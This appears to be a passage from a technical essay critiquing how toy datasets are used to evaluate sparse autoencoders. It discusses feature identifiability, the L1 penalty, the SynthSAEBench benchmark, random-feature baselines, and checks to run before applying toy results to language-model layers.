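No method can recover two planted features from the data if both are always present with equal strength. Suppose "red" points east and "round" points north. Every activation then lies on a line pointing northeast, and a single northeast feature would have produced exactly the same data.

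If the two strengths instead vary independently between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square whose sides run east and north. A northeast feature and a northwest feature can't replace the planted pair, because any sample with more red than round would need a negative amount of the northwest feature, which an SAE can't produce. The reply fails in this case because the planted directions can be identified from the data.

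The original experiment is harder to judge because it had a feature at both ends of each axis, so the four diagonals could reconstruct every sample as accurately as the four planted directions. With independent strengths, the planted directions can still be identified from the shape of the data, which form a square with its sides along the planted axes. Planted diagonals would have produced a square rotated by 45 degrees. But the L1 penalty favors the diagonals. The table gives the average sum of feature values for a perfect reconstruction, assuming strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lower sum means a lower penalty.

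| Samples | Planted directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Color and shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% with only a color or only a shape, the rest as in the row above | 0.63 | 0.77 |

These figures fit the study's results but aren't taken from it. The SAEs tended to learn diagonals in the first two cases. When most samples contained a single feature, they learned the planted directions more often, but not reliably. The planted directions have the lower penalty in that case, so the remaining errors came from training, not from the data or the loss.

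The post's author accepted the criticism that the true features of the equal-strength data weren't the ones he had claimed. The same criticism has little force against Simon and colleagues' toy data, in which random sets of five features fire with independent strengths, and a centered SAE does find the planted directions. However, the offset in their data could also be described as a 101st feature that is always on, and an SAE that learned a feature for it would then be correct.

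With toy data, the experimenter can at least settle such questions by calculating the penalty of the true features. This isn't possible for a language model, because nobody knows what its true features are.

### From agreement to validity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the five language-model findings that SynthSAEBench reproduces as evidence that its results transfer to real SAEs. But they acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap, since nobody knows the real values. They could match only what is measurable, such as the length of the activations. The artificial activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, like those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Many other ways of generating activations would give the same lengths, including some with a large offset.

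They also retuned the JumpReLU SAEs, starting with a threshold of 1.0, whereas Simon and colleagues start at 0.001 on real activations. One of the five findings is that JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well, but the researchers got this result after adjusting JumpReLU to do better on the toy data.

Retuning the threshold is legitimate because a threshold only makes sense relative to the size of the feature values, and an SAE with a badly chosen one would fail for uninteresting reasons. Simon and colleagues also choose a separate learning rate for each network. But the small number of dead features in SynthSAEBench's JumpReLU SAEs shows what is possible after tuning, which doesn't predict how many features will die on a language model with the usual settings.

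### Whether toy data is a minimum test

A more modest argument for toy data is that failing an easy test would be informative even if passing it weren't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Every planted feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so they say a design that fails there has "little hope" on a real language model.

The argument works only if the toy data is easier in every way that matters to the failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's appendix casts doubt on this. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15, which they describe as substantially more overlap than trillions of features would cause in a modern language model. They say it is roughly the overlap a billion features would cause in a model with about 2,000 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B.

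They approximate this cosine as $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions. That seems to be missing a factor of two, because it gives 0.11 for their benchmark, while $\sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$ gives 0.16. The second formula also matches their statement that ten trillion features fall below 0.1 at 6,000 dimensions. Either way, the number of dimensions matters far more than the number of features, and toy data usually has few dimensions.

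A feature gets interference from every other feature active on the same input, not just from its closest neighbors. If $m$ others are active with equal strength, their combined interference is about $\sqrt{m/D}$ of that strength, which is about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. A model with Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would reach the same level with about 100 active features, which is quite plausible. So it's unclear whether the benchmark is harder or easier overall.

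Trained networks may also arrange their features better than a random generator does. In the color-and-shape example, the network assigned opposite directions to features that never occur together. SynthSAEBench spreads its directions apart regardless of which features fire together.

The best argument for the minimum test is that simple probes detected the planted features more accurately than the best SAE did. The features are detectable despite the overlap, so overlap alone can't explain the SAE's lower score. But probes learn from labeled examples. Finding features without labels is harder, and overlap could add to that difficulty.

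*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more extreme toy dataset, with 3,200 features planted in 100 dimensions and about 20 active per sample. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature.

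Interference in this toy data is about 0.44, twice as high as in SynthSAEBench. By a rough estimate, an encoder that knew every planted direction and picked the 20 largest dot products would identify only about 7 of the 20 active features. A model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need more than 400 active features to be this crowded. Failure on such data therefore doesn't imply failure on a language model. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK also suggests the outcome depends heavily on details of the sparsity rule.

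In a more realistic version of the toy data, some features were tens of thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the planted features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. These percentages count rare and common features equally, but the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Calculations from the data recipe show that the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all firings, and the most common 7–9% account for 50–60%. TopK's result is therefore poor for finding rare concepts but quite good for describing typical inputs.

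### How well random features do

Korznikov and colleagues also asked how much of an SAE's performance on language models depends on learning the right features. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random encoder weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
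- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The restricted SAEs' headline scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether editing features changes only the intended fact. The difference was larger for explained variance, where the restricted SAEs scored 0.79 and the ordinary ones 0.85.

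At least the explained-variance figure seems to come from the soft-frozen version, whose features are not fully random. A feature that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can turn until its cosine with that direction is 0.6, whereas the best of the 73,728 random directions in the Gemma SAE would typically reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal. Its high scores show that the tests barely distinguish fully trained features from ones that training could only partly adjust, not that random features are as good as trained ones.

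Centering revived dead features and helped SAEs on ESM3 capture more biological concepts, but each extra live feature is also another chance to match a concept. Simon and colleagues compared their monosemanticity scores with those of single neurons, which were near zero. They didn't report results for a partly random SAE with the same number of live features, which would show how much of the gain comes just from having more of them.

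Toy data is good for developing such baselines because the experimenter can also measure what a perfect SAE would score. In his audit of SAE tests, Chanin included two SAEs with random weights, one adjusted to an L0 of about 25. Matching L0 matters because a random SAE that fires too often or too rarely could score badly for that reason alone.

### Checks before applying a toy result to a language model

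A toy claim about dead features should pass these checks before anyone uses it to choose a training method for a language model:

- Separate what follows from the SAE's arithmetic from what depends on the artificial data. The shift caused by an offset needs no further toy evidence, but a claim about recovering true features does need support from real activations.
- Measure the real layer and find where it falls in the toy range. For the offset account, this means γ after token normalization, the effective rank, how heavy the tails are, and the offset per coordinate divided by the learning rate. If the layer is outside the range, the toy percentages and step counts don't apply.
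- Work out whether other directions could have produced the same toy data, and whether the planted solution actually has a lower loss than the one the SAE learned.
- Compare the SAE with a random dictionary that has the same L0 and the same number of live features.
- Try to break the result by making the data less convenient. Rare features, unequal strengths and a dictionary that is too small are good places to start, since the default offset experiments have none of them. Report any SAE settings that had to change.
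- Predict what an intervention will do to the real layer before running it, and choose one for which rival explanations predict something different. If an offset is killing the features, starting the bias at the geometric median should revive them. If they stay dead, the offset wasn't the only cause, however well centering worked on the toy data.
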